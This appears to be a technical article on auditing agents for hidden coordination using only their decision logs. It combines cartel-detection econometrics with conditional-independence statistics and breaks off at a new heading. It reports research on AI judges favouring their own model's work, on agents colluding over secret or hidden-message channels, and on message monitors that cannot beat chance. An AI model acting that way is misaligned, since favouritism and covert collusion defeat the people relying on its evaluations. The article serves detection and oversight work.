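# Detecting hidden coordination from outcome data alone

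## What an outcome-only audit sees and what it tries to infer

In an outcome-only audit, an auditor tries to work out from a record of agents' decisions whether the agents are secretly coordinating or favouring one another. The agents may be firms bidding for contracts, people judging a competition, or AI models grading other models' work. The auditor can see their bids, scores, votes or verdicts, and any recorded circumstances of each decision, but not their messages, their reasoning or, where the agents are software, their internal workings. Most of the methods come from statistics and from the economics of cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to keep prices up instead of competing.

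Suppose a company uses AI agents from several suppliers and has another AI model mark each finished task pass or fail. Over three months, the checker passes 70% of the tasks done by agents built on the same model as itself and 55% of the rest. These figures are made up, but AI judges do sometimes favor their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave AI judges pass-or-fail criteria that a program could verify. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the output was its own.

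In the made-up case, the auditor has only the verdicts, and several explanations fit them. Agents built on the checker's model may do better work. The checker may reward a style close to its own. The agents may leave a mark in their output that the checker responds to. Somebody at the supplier may also have arranged the outcome.

A good log records which evaluator gave each verdict, whose work it judged, when, and facts about the task such as its type and length. It rarely records whether the work deserved to pass. As Pombal and colleagues point out, people use AI judges because they usually have no answer key. Logs can also leave out decisions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) complains in *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) that the UK publishes who won each public contract but has no central record of the losing bids, which investigators need most. A company has the same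 problem if it keeps the final verdict of a panel of AI judges but not the individual votes.

### Four claims

An auditor looking at the 70% and the 55% might make any of four claims, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

Dependence is the weakest relationship that an outcome-only audit tries to infer. Two agents' decisions are dependent if knowing one helps to predict the other, which can happen even if the agents have no contact. For example, people who must pick the same meeting place without talking tend to choose a famous landmark, an obvious choice that game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compared more than twenty language models on similar tasks. According to Cahyono's summary of that work in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), models from the same family more often made the same choice.

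An evaluator shows favouritism when it gives a related agent's work a better verdict than it would give the same work from an unrelated agent. Related agents share the evaluator's model, model family, developer or operator. The fifteen-point gap does not establish favouritism, because the two groups of agents did different work. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports favouritism of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points for four model families, based on more careful comparisons.

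A claim about a hidden channel goes further. It means that one agent's private information or choice reaches another agent by an unrecorded route, such as a shared file or a phrase that works as a signal, and changes what that agent decides. This is a claim about cause and effect, so the natural way to check it is to open or close the route and watch the decisions. *Colosseum* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave two AI agents a secret channel without telling them to collude. Both the agents' actions and their messages shifted, compared with a control group that had no such channel. An auditor who has only an old log can't run this kind of test, because the decisions have already been made.

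The strongest claim is that the agents, or the people running them, coordinate intentionally to get the result. Favouritism can do plenty of damage without that intent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate the same action twice, once presented as new material from a user and once as something the model itself had just done. The models were more lenient in the second case. In one test, a model became five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted by the researchers. The paper considers this leniency unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion between AI monitors, though both let bad code through.

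Cartel law shows that the four claims do not form a strict sequence. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) separates explicit collusion, where firms communicate directly, from tacit collusion, where they coordinate through a mutual understanding without talking. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can see each other's prices. Each knows that a cut would start a price war, so neither cuts. They have intent but no hidden channel, and in most jurisdictions their conduct is legal. Harrington says the distinction matters but that his analysis will largely ignore it, because economic theory is too weak to tell the two apart.

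AI agents raise the same difficulty, and Cahyono's experiment shows this clearly. Two agents repeatedly check each other's work under a rule that lets them accept it only after reading a complete log. The log never fits through the 200-character channel between them, so the only verdict that follows the rule is "reject". However, the agents are rewarded for correct verdicts, which means they get a higher reward for answering "accept". Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept, so the verdicts alone are enough to classify it.

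Some pairs came to accept by agreeing to it in their chat. In others, one agent privately relaxed the rule and no agreement followed. In the two models that showed both types, pairs of both types kept accepting in 100% of episodes after the reward silently stopped. An auditor with only the verdicts would see identical acceptances and could not tell which pairs had made a deal.

Even counting collusive episodes depends on a known right answer, which most audits lack. Cahyono had a clean baseline because agents that never received a reward rejected every time or nearly so, and no pair of them ever colluded. He also tried two market settings but abandoned them because new agents there had no competitive habit to compare against.

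### Easy items and hard items

The commonest way to go wrong is to treat dependence as evidence of contact. A small example shows how large the error can be.

Two evaluators grade the same items as pass or fail. Half the items are easy and half are hard. Each evaluator passes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. They never communicate, and neither knows what the other decided.

Each evaluator passes half the items overall. Both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the easy items and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the hard ones, which averages to 41%. If their verdicts were independent across all items, both would pass the same item only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. The correlation between their verdicts is the difference, 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, divided by the variance of a verdict, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This gives 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

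| Items | Each evaluator passes | Both would pass if independent | Both pass | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Hard | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| All | 50% | 25% | 41% | 0.64 |

Difficulty is a common cause here because it affects both verdicts, and neither verdict influences the other. Within each difficulty level, the correlation disappears. The verdicts are conditionally independent, which means that once the auditor knows how hard an item is, one evaluator's verdict gives no further information about the other's.

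Competing firms' bids in auctions can also rise and fall together, Harrington notes, because the same publicly known cost factors affect them all. Economists use a regression test on pairs of bidders to look for correlation that remains after removing those factors. This adjustment requires a record of the common cause, so if nobody wrote down which items were hard, the auditor cannot adjust the 0.64.

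A statistical test's false-positive rate is how often it raises an alarm when there is no coordination. If an auditor has 100 items and wants a 5% false-positive rate, and assumes that honest evaluators' verdicts are unrelated, the test should raise an alarm when the correlation exceeds about 0.2 in either direction. Our two honest evaluators have a true correlation of 0.64, so the alarm goes off almost every time, and their false-positive rate is close to 100% rather than the 5% the auditor expects. Testing within each difficulty level brings it back to roughly 5%.

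Power is how often the test raises an alarm when there is coordination of a stated kind and strength. Suppose the second evaluator secretly copies the first one's verdict on a random tenth of the items and judges the rest as before. Neither evaluator's pass rate changes, but the share of items that both pass rises from 41% to 41.9%. The correlation between their verdicts within each difficulty level is now 0.1. With 100 items, the test will detect the copying about one time in six. Detecting it nine times in ten takes around 1,050 items.

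Larger effects can be detected with less data. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of AI judges of medical answers, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) calculated in advance that they would need about 114 comparisons to distinguish a judge that prefers its own model's answer 65% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time. The calculation used a 5% false-positive rate and 90% power.

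The words "of a stated kind" matter as much as the sample size. In an early draft of his survey, Harrington points out that colluding firms can pass the standard tests by calculating their competitive bids and raising them all by the same percentage. More data does not help detect this scheme.

### Screens and proof

Cartel investigators faced this problem long before AI models became a concern, because bid rigging leaves the same kind of evidence. The firms keep their agreement secret, but they still have to submit bids, and public buyers keep records. A cover bid, which a firm designs to lose so that the auction looks competitive, can be complete, professional and carefully priced, so an official looking at one contract has no reason to suspect it. According to the CMA, the pattern may appear only across many contracts, buyers and years. The CMA also cites research suggesting that authorities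 detect fewer than one cartel in five. Cartel members are also confessing less often. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), a background note for competition authorities, reports that their applications for leniency fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020.

Authorities therefore use screens, which are statistical tests for choosing which cases to investigate. Harrington describes three stages: screening to identify suspicious markets, verification to try to rule out competition as an explanation, and prosecution to persuade a court. In the United States, he adds, economic evidence is usually not enough at the last stage without some evidence of coordination. According to the OECD note, a screen can neither prove a breach nor rule one out.

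When rigging is rare, even an accurate screen can flag more honest tenders than rigged ones. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority assumes, for a cautious estimate of costs, that rigging affects 2% of the country's public procurement. At that rate, 20 of every 1,000 tenders are rigged. A screen that catches 90% of rigged tenders would flag 18 of them, but with a 5% false-positive rate it would also flag 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only about a quarter of the 67 flags would be correct, and few real screens have error rates that low. South Korea's screening system at one point gave so many tenders a high score that officials struggled to choose which to investigate.

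The value of a flag depends on what investigators find next. The Swiss competition authority opened a case against road builders in the See-Gaster region based on a screen, spent more than three years on it, and fined eight firms about 5 million francs. In Brazil, two bidders for fire-protection contracts gave the same email address, and the Brazilian authority then screened their tenders. Based on the results, a judge allowed raids on 14 companies, where officials found evidence that firms had exchanged sensitive information.

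A case in Mexico came closest to proof from data alone. The competition authority fined drug suppliers after finding identical winning prices, rotating winners and converging market shares, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2015. But the authority could also show that the companies knew each other, travelled together and communicated.

A screen can also be too weak to start an investigation. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Levelling the playing field?*, the EU's General Court annulled part of a decision to inspect the tyre maker Michelin because the European Commission's screening had not produced "sufficiently serious evidence" for the earlier period under suspicion.

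### Why people now ask this about AI agents

AI models now negotiate, trade, write code and check each other's results, often with no person reading their messages. Monitoring those messages is the obvious safeguard, but it may fail. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) began the current line of research on why. It studied agents that hide messages inside innocent-looking text and noted that a badly specified objective could produce this behaviour without any intent to deceive.

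If two agents share a secret key, or even a convention, a message can carry information for the partner and still look statistically like any other message. According to *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026), no monitor that reads only messages can then beat chance. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examines another approach, which trains small classifiers on a model's internal activity. A company that rents its AI evaluator from a supplier usually can't access that activity, but it does have the evaluator's verdicts.

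Proposals for responding to flags of possible collusion borrow from cartel authorities. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes only closer scrutiny for low-confidence flags, an audit and restrictions on the agents' communication for medium-confidence flags, and sanctions only for high-confidence flags.

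## Testing whether two agents' decisions are related after known causes are removed

Splitting the items into easy and hard was enough to remove the correlation between two honest evaluators. But real decisions depend on many circumstances, and most of them, like distance or workload, don't fall into two groups. Bajari and Ye (2003) set out the usual way to remove the effects of these circumstances in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*. They worked out what bids must look like if firms are competing, then checked whether road contractors in the American Midwest bid that way.

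### What competitive bids look like

In their model, several firms want the same contract. Each hands in a sealed bid, the lowest bid wins, and the buyer pays the winner what it bid. Each firm knows its own cost but has only a rough idea of its rivals' costs, based on public facts such as how far each rival is from the site and how much other work it has taken on. A higher bid earns more if it wins, but it wins less often. So a firm with cost c chooses the bid b that maximises

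(b − c) × Q(b),

where Q(b) is the probability that every rival bids more than b.

Bajari and Ye prove that bids fit this model if and only if they meet five conditions:

1. Conditional independence: the firms' bids are unrelated, given the public facts about costs.
2. Every firm's bids cover the same range.
3. Exchangeability: if two firms swapped circumstances, their bidding patterns would swap too.
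4. Monotonicity: a firm bids more when its cost is higher.
5. The lowest possible bid implies the same cost whichever firm makes it, and so does the highest.

An auditor can test bids against these conditions, and bids that break any of them did not come from this kind of competition. Passing is less informative, because for any bids that meet all five conditions, there is some set of costs at which honest firms would have bid exactly that way. A cartel can therefore pass, as in Harrington's example of a uniform percentage increase.

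The auditor also needs circumstances that vary from one contract to the next. If distances and workloads never change, bids that meet the other four conditions fit a competitive market and a market with a partial cartel equally well, and collecting more bids doesn't help.

Bajari and Ye tested conditional independence and exchangeability but not monotonicity, largely because no good test for it existed, according to *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Hsu, Li and colleagues built one and applied it to Nordic asphalt contracts. They found evidence against monotonicity in the data where an earlier study had detected collusion, and none where it had not. Bidding mistakes or wrong beliefs about rivals could also violate monotonicity.

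### From bids to residuals

The Midwestern contracts were for seal coating, spreading oil and crushed rock on a road to make it last longer. Public bodies in Minnesota and the Dakotas awarded 495 of these contracts between 1994 and 1998. The owner of the largest firm in this market had served a year in prison for bid rigging in the 1980s, and the owners of two other firms had paid fines.

The tests use the 138 contracts that had a usable cost estimate from an engineer, with 450 bids between them. Bajari and Ye first divide each bid by the estimate, so that small and large jobs are comparable. They then fit a regression, which predicts this ratio from

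- the firm's distance from the site,
- how much of its capacity is already in use,
- the distance of its nearest rival,
- the spare capacity of its least busy rival,
- how much of its past work was in that state.

Each contract also gets its own constant, to absorb anything that raises or lowers all the bids on it. The eleven largest firms get their own constants and, for the first four items, their own slopes, so that one firm can react more strongly to distance than another. In a simpler version with the same slopes for every firm, going from idle to fully booked raised a firm's bid by about 17% of the engineer's estimate.

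The residual is the firm's actual bid minus the bid the regression predicts. If the regression predicts a bid of 1.05 times the estimate and the firm bids 1.12 times, the residual is 0.07. For each pair of firms, the auditor takes the contracts on which both bid and calculates the correlation between their residuals. Bajari and Ye required at least four shared contracts. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), which applies the same tests, requires five.

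The test has to compare pairs of agents. In simulations reported in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test on pairs of bidders always detected strong coordination that tests on a single bidder's record could not detect.

Chance alone will produce some correlation, so the auditor needs to know how much is too much. The Fisher transformation turns a correlation r, measured over n shared contracts, into the statistic

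½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] × √(n − 3).

If the true correlation is zero, this statistic approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so values above 1.96 or below −1.96 occur about 5% of the time.

Suppose two firms share 60 tenders and their residuals correlate at 0.35. The Fisher transformation of 0.35 is 0.365, and multiplying it by √57, or 7.55, gives a test statistic of about 2.76. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true correlation is zero, is about 0.006, which looks like strong evidence of a correlation.

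But suppose these two are among ten bidders, and the auditor found them by checking all 45 possible pairs. At a 5% false-positive rate per pair, an honest market would produce two or three false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is around 90%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to 0.05 / 45, or about 0.0011, and the pair's result is no longer statistically significant.

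With 60 shared tenders and a true correlation of 0.35, the correction cuts the chance of detecting the pair from 79% to 31%. A measured correlation of 0.35 would need 83 shared tenders to reach the stricter threshold.

An auditor of AI evaluators can often test fewer pairs, because the supplier or model name shows in advance which agents are related. If only three of the 45 pairs are related, and the auditor commits before looking at the data to testing only those, the threshold is about 0.017 and a p-value of 0.006 is still significant.

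### When identity matters

Some agreements leave no correlation in the residuals. Suppose two firms agree that whichever is nearer to the site should win, and the other will bid high. Their bids now depend on distance in a way that competition can't explain. But the regression includes distance and has separate slopes for each firm, so those slopes can absorb the effect of the agreement as an unusually strong reaction to distance. The residuals may then be ordinary noise, unrelated between the two firms, and the correlation test won't detect the agreement.

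An exchangeability test compares the slopes themselves. If only costs matter, two firms should react in the same way to their own distance and workload, and to their rivals'. Bajari and Ye fit the regression twice, once with separate slopes for the two firms and once with four shared slopes, and measure how much worse the second version fits:

F = [(S_shared − S_separate) / 4] / [S_separate / 256].

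Here S is the sum of squared residuals, 4 is the number of slopes the firms have to share, and 256 is the number of bids minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. A large F means the two firms behave differently even in the same circumstances.

The auditor has to compare the partners with firms outside the agreement. If both partners follow the nearest-firm rule, they have the same steep slopes, so a test that compares them only with each other will pass them. Honest firms can also fail, for instance because one has older trucks, which make long journeys more expensive.

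For AI evaluators, exchangeability tests for favouritism more directly than correlation does. A checker that gives related agents a fixed bonus may have residuals uncorrelated with any other checker's, but its verdicts would change if the names on two equally good pieces of work were swapped.

### What the Midwestern bids showed

Twenty-three pairs of firms had bid against each other often enough to test. Four pairs failed the correlation test at the 5% level, and one other pair failed the exchangeability test. The p-values for the correlations below follow from the statistics Bajari and Ye report.

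| Firms | Contracts both bid on | Correlation of residuals | p-value, correlation | p-value, exchangeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 67 | −0.52 | below 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 2 | 15 | −0.74 | 0.0009 | 0.30 |
| 5 and 14 | 10 | −0.70 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 6 and 7 | 7 | −0.79 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 2 and 5 | 76 | −0.15 | 0.19 | 0.004 |

Three of the pairs rarely met, and people in the industry told Bajari and Ye that those firms worked in different parts of the market. That left two pairs, firms 2 and 4 and firms 2 and 5, which Bajari and Ye call "merely a candidate set of cartels". The owners of firms 2 and 5 were among those punished in the 1980s. But a Bonferroni correction for 23 pairs lowers the significance threshold to about 0.002, and the result for firms 2 and 5 is not statistically significant at that level.

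All four significant correlations are negative, so when one firm bid more than predicted, the other tended to bid less. Bajari and Ye point out that cover bidding could produce this pattern, since one partner has to bid high when the other bids low. They couldn't think of a missing cost that would push firms 2 and 4 in opposite directions.

Another possible explanation is the regression itself. Giving each contract its own constant forces the residuals on that contract to add up to zero. With two bidders, one residual is then exactly the negative of the other. With three honest bidders whose bids are equally variable, any two residuals have a correlation of −0.5. These contracts attracted about 3.3 bids each, so a correlation of −0.52 may be close to what honest firms would produce, and zero is the wrong benchmark. The same thing happens with a panel of three AI judges if the auditor subtracts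 each item's average score. The auditor can get a better benchmark by simulating independent bidders or judges and running the same regression on the simulated data.

Pairs of firms can also fail the test because the regression leaves out a relevant circumstance. Bajari and Ye's first regression did not include how much a firm had worked in the state, and many pairs failed. When they described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately said that knowing a state's regulations matters, so Bajari and Ye added the variable. Two pairs still failed, and the contractors had no such explanation for them. Two firms' residuals will also move together if both always use the same subcontractor's quote and a third firm doesn't.

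To go further, Bajari and Ye compared three complete accounts of the market: everyone competes, firms 2 and 4 collude, or firms 2 and 5 collude. Under each account, a bid reveals the cost behind it:

c = b − 1 / Σ [g(b) / (1 − G(b))].

The sum runs over the firm's rivals. G(b) is the probability that a rival bids below b, and g(b) is the density of its bids at b, so each term measures how likely that rival is to undercut a slightly higher bid. If a supposed rival is really a partner, its term drops out, which makes the sum smaller, so the same bid implies a lower cost and a larger markup.

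Two experienced contractors had told the economists that a typical markup was 5% and that only one in a hundred was above 15%. If the firms were competing, a tenth of the implied markups were above 24%. That threshold rose to 34% if firms 2 and 4 were colluding, and to 58% if firms 2 and 5 were. Assuming collusion also implied more negative costs, which make little sense. Using Bayes's theorem to combine prior beliefs with the data, the economists found that the probability of competition was almost 1.

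That number is less decisive than it sounds. The competitive account matched the experts' views best of the three, but even it produced far more high markups than they thought possible. Both experts also ran firms that were among the eleven largest bidders in the data. Contractors know their market well, but they are also the people an auditor is checking, and a colluding contractor would have good reason to say that margins are thin. Bajari and Ye do not treat any of their tests as definitive proof.

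The tests can also flag far more pairs of firms than an investigator could use. Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, applied them to 724 California road projects. Of the 14 pairs that had bid together at least 15 times, nearly all failed the correlation test, 12 failed the exchangeability test, and every pair failed at least one. Nobody had established that a cartel existed, so they used the flagged firms only as a worst case for estimating costs. They too gave each project its own constant. With slightly more than four bidders on average, that alone would push the correlation between an honest pair's bids to roughly −0.3.

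*A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) cites research in which these tests missed too many colluding pairs in the Ticino cartel in Switzerland.

### Yes-or-no decisions

An auditor can calculate residuals even when an evaluator only passes or fails work. The auditor codes a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, predicts the probability of a pass from the recorded circumstances, and subtracts that probability from the coded result. If an item had a predicted 90% chance of passing and the evaluator failed it, the residual is −0.9.

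Fisher's formula is less reliable for pass/fail data like this, especially when almost everything passes, so shuffling is safer. The auditor shuffles one evaluator's verdicts among items with the same recorded circumstances, so that easy items swap only with easy items. This breaks any link with the other evaluator's verdicts while keeping the effect of difficulty. The auditor repeats the shuffle a few thousand times and counts how often a correlation as large as the real one appears by chance.

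Exchangeability can also be tested on paired results. Suppose a checker grades the same 200 tasks done by two agents, one related to it and one unrelated. On 42 tasks, it passes only one of the two agents. If their work is equally good and identity makes no difference, each agent should be the only one to pass on about 21 of those tasks. In this hypothetical log, the related agent alone passes on 30 and the unrelated agent alone on 12. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, gives (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.7, and a p-value of about 0.006. So the agents are not interchangeable to this checker, although the related agent may have done better work.

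Aradillas-Lopez and Kosenkova (2022), in *A nonparametric test for cooperation in discrete games*, use almost the same comparison and draw the opposite conclusion from it. They consider two companies that each decide whether to expand in a town. If the companies cooperate, they choose whatever is best for them jointly. When their recorded circumstances match, and their joint aim treats both equally, neither has a special claim to be the one that expands. Writing 1 for "expands" and 0 for "doesn't", cooperation therefore implies

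P(1, 0) = P(0, 1).

Companies acting separately can break this equality, for example if a town has room for only one new store and one company usually gets there first. The test therefore starts by assuming that the companies cooperate, and a low p-value is evidence that they don't. Aradillas-Lopez and Kosenkova treat asymmetry as a reason to think that the companies are acting alone, whereas Bajari and Ye treat it as a reason for suspicion.

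In simulations with 1,000 observations, the test wrongly rejected cooperation about 5% of the time, as intended, and correctly rejected it in 74% to 99% of the non-cooperative cases. With 250 observations, it correctly rejected cooperation in 31% to 62% of those cases.

They then looked at where two American hardware chains, Lowe's and Home Depot, opened stores between 2008 and 2022. Across 954 local markets, Lowe's expanded alone in 13.4% and Home Depot alone in 5.2%. Once they matched on nearby stores and distance to a distribution centre, the test firmly rejected cooperation. In the smaller half of the markets, each chain expanded alone in 4.2%, and the test could not reject cooperation.

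This is weak evidence that the chains cooperate in small towns. Two similar companies deciding separately could also end up with equal rates, as Aradillas-Lopez and Kosenkova acknowledge. The test also relies on few cases, since 4.2% of the smaller half is only about 20 markets for each chain.

An auditor who applies this method to AI evaluators must first decide what cooperation would look like. Two evaluators that agree to pass each other's work equally often would satisfy the equation, but a pair in which only one does the favours would not, so they would look independent.

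### Dependence that a correlation misses

A correlation of zero rules out only a linear relation. Suppose one judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often. A second judge gives a 3 whenever the first gives a 2, and a 1 otherwise. The first score determines the second, but the correlation is zero.

Mutual information picks up this kind of dependence. It measures how much knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about the other:

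I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The sum runs over every combination of decisions. Here p(x, y) is how often x and y occur together, and p(x) p(y) is how often they would occur together if they were independent. The result is in bits and is zero only if the decisions are independent. For the two judges it is 0.92 bits.

Mutual information also works for choices with no natural order, such as the moves in rock-paper-scissors. In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (2022), Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava proposed it as a general way to detect collusion between players. They report that it could detect different levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extended version worked in poker.

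Rock-paper-scissors is a simple case because honest players have good reason to choose at random and independently. In poker, even honest players' actions depend on one another because players see and react to each other's bets. Honest AI evaluators' verdicts on the same work can also be related, because the work's difficulty affects both. In the earlier example of easy and hard items, the two honest evaluators' verdicts share 0.32 bits of mutual information across all items but none within either difficulty level. The auditor therefore has to calculate mutual information separately for each set of circumstances.

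Mutual information estimated from a small sample tends to be too high, because the estimate can't be negative and chance patterns raise it. Suppose two players choose at random among three moves, except that in a random tenth of rounds the first player's choice determines the second's. The true mutual information is about 0.014 bits. Over 100 rounds, two independent players would show about 0.029 bits on average, roughly twice as much. Shuffling one player's moves among rounds with matched circumstances also gives a fair benchmark here.

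Items are simple to match on difficulty when the log records only "easy" or "hard". But if the log records each task's exact word count, few items match exactly, and anyone testing for conditional independence must assume something about how length affects the verdicts.

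## Why conditional independence cannot be tested without assumptions

The auditor can use exact word counts to compare tasks of similar length, but that assumes a few extra words make little difference. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

Let X and Y be two agents' decisions on a case, and let Z be the recorded circumstances, which vary continuously. Choose a false-positive rate α, such as 5%. For any number of independent cases, the theorem is:

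If a test's probability of raising an alarm is at most α for every distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, then it is also at most α for every distribution in which they are not.

So a test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every possible honest pair will also flag every dependent pair at most 5% of the time. The auditor would do as well by ignoring the log and flagging 5% of pairs at random. Collecting more cases doesn't help. The theorem also holds when the decisions are only pass or fail, since only Z has to be continuous.

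*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of the problem. Two agents each add their own random noise to the thirtieth decimal digit of Z. The resulting decisions have a correlation of about 0.89, and Z looks irrelevant unless the auditor happens to check that digit. But the decisions are independent given that digit.

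Shah and Peters's proof takes any dependent pair and builds an honest pair that looks the same. It rounds off the first agent's decision and writes the result into the far-off digits of Z. The new Z can be arbitrarily close to the old one, yet it contains the first agent's decision, so once Z is known, the second agent's decision adds no information about the first's. A test that flags the dependent pair more than 5% of the time will therefore also flag some honest pair more than 5% of the time. No real evaluator behaves like this, but the theorem covers every conceivable honest pair.

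Ordinary independence, with no Z to account for, doesn't have this problem. If two agents' decisions are unrelated, every pairing of one agent's decisions with the other's is equally likely, so a shuffling test has the correct false-positive rate however the decisions are distributed.

Most tests in practical use come with a weaker guarantee. For each honest pair, the false-positive rate eventually settles at 5% or below, but nobody can say how many cases that will take. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no test with this guarantee can eventually detect every dependence. For any such test, there is some dependent pair that it will flag barely more than 5% of the time, however long the log. Statisticians had hoped that a test could detect every dependence, and two published arguments that one existed turned out to have gaps.

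Sutherland also showed what remains possible. The auditor estimates the strength of the dependence, D, picks a threshold δ, and raises an alarm with probability

α + (1 − α) × min(1, D/δ).

With enough data, this test will detect any dependence above the threshold, and if α is 5%, it will detect a dependence half that size 52.5% of the time. But there is no upper limit on how much data this requires, because the estimate of D can take arbitrarily many samples to become accurate.

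### When a valid test exists

If Z has only a few values, such as "easy" and "hard", the auditor can shuffle within each value and the theorem doesn't apply. This depends on how often each value repeats. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, proved that testing is also nearly hopeless when Z has so many distinct values that they repeat extremely rarely. For example, recording length in whole words doesn't help much if every task has a different word count.

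A valid test also exists if the auditor knows the distribution of one of the variables given Z, as when a coin toss decides which of two agents does each task. To test whether the verdict depends on which agent did the work, the auditor can simulate the coin tosses thousands of times and count how often the simulated assignments fit the verdicts at least as well as the real one. This works no matter how task length affects the verdicts.

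Otherwise the auditor has to assume some limit on how strangely the agents behave. The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar circumstances lead to similar chances of each decision. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a form of smoothness makes testing possible even when the logged measurements are rounded, and that only one of the two agents has to satisfy it. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead assumes that a relationship runs in one direction, for example that a harder task never has a better chance of passing.

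If the auditor assumes smoothness, they can group tasks into bins of similar length and shuffle verdicts within each bin. Wide bins cause false alarms because the tasks inside them still differ, and narrow bins leave few verdicts to shuffle. A longer log makes the false alarms worse. Under one version of the smoothness assumption, Kim and colleagues' upper limit on the excess false-positive rate grows with √n × h², where n is the number of tasks and h is the width of the widest bin. An auditor who collects sixteen times as many tasks has to halve the bin width to keep the same limit.

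Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, found that bins can be very small. The auditor sorts the tasks by length and pairs each one with its neighbour, say 410 words with 412. Only pairs in which each evaluator passes exactly one of the two tasks are informative. If the evaluators are independent given length, they should pass the same task in about half of these pairs. If they pass the same task in 40 of 60 informative pairs, the chance of at least that many matches under independence is about 0.007. Chen and colleagues proved that using pairs loses at most a constant amount of power when decisions vary smoothly with circumstances.

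### The generalised covariance measure

Pairing neighbours gets harder when the log records length, topic, language and time of day, because few tasks are close on everything. Shah and Peters therefore proposed a test based on regression, the generalised covariance measure (GCM):

1. Predict the first agent's decision from Z, using any regression method, and take the residual.
2. Do the same for the second agent.
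3. For each case i, multiply the two residuals to get Rᵢ.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error:

T = √n × mean(R) / sd(R).

If the agents are conditionally independent and the regressions are accurate enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the usual cut-offs of ±1.96 apply. The regressions can be anything from a straight line to a machine-learning model. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), using straight lines makes the resulting test close to Fisher's test, which Bajari and Ye's approach uses on pairs of bidders.

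The two regressions are accurate enough if the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of cases. Each mean squared error is the average squared gap between the regression's predictions and the agent's true average decision in the same circumstances. With 10,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, for example, the product has to be well below 0.0001, so if both regressions are equally good, their typical errors have to be well below ten percentage points. This requirement is fairly mild because a very good regression for one agent can make up for a mediocre one for the other.

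But no regression method meets it for every possible honest pair. Shah and Peters simulated two independent agents whose decisions followed the same wavy curve in Z, plus separate noise. At each sample size (100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases), they found a curve wavy enough to push the false-positive rate above 5%, because the regressions didn't fit the waves, which then remained in both sets of residuals.

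The GCM looks only at the average product of residuals, and another of Shah and Peters's examples shows why it does not look for every kind of dependence. Let Z, N₁ and N₂ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let the two decisions be

X = Z × N₁ and Y = Z × N₂.

We can treat the size of Z as how ambiguous a piece of work is, and X and Y as how far two judges' scores fall from the usual score. The scores are independent given Z. The best prediction of X or Y is zero whatever Z is, so the residuals are X and Y themselves. These are uncorrelated because N₁ and N₂ have unrelated signs. But both scores tend to fall far from the usual score when the work is ambiguous, so the squared residuals have a correlation of 0.25.

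The mutual information between these residuals is positive, so two honest judges will look connected to an auditor who calculates it. Fisher's test also fails here because it assumes that the product of the residuals has a variance of 1. The true variance is 3, which makes the test's false-positive rate about 26% instead of 5%. The GCM avoids this error by measuring the spread of the products directly.

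However, the GCM can miss coordination that changes direction between cases. If two evaluators secretly agree on short tasks and oppose each other on long ones, the products of their residuals can average zero. Kernel tests, which compare residuals among cases with similar circumstances, can find such patterns, but they can also pick up mistakes in the regressions. In two simulations by He and colleagues, a kernel test with a target false-positive rate of 5% had actual rates of 21% and 10%. Fitting the regressions on separate data did not solve the problem. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez, 2026) presents a kernel test that works with many kinds of regression. In the paper's simulations, the test often controlled false positives better than existing tests when used with tree-based regressions.

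### When the log records difficulty too coarsely

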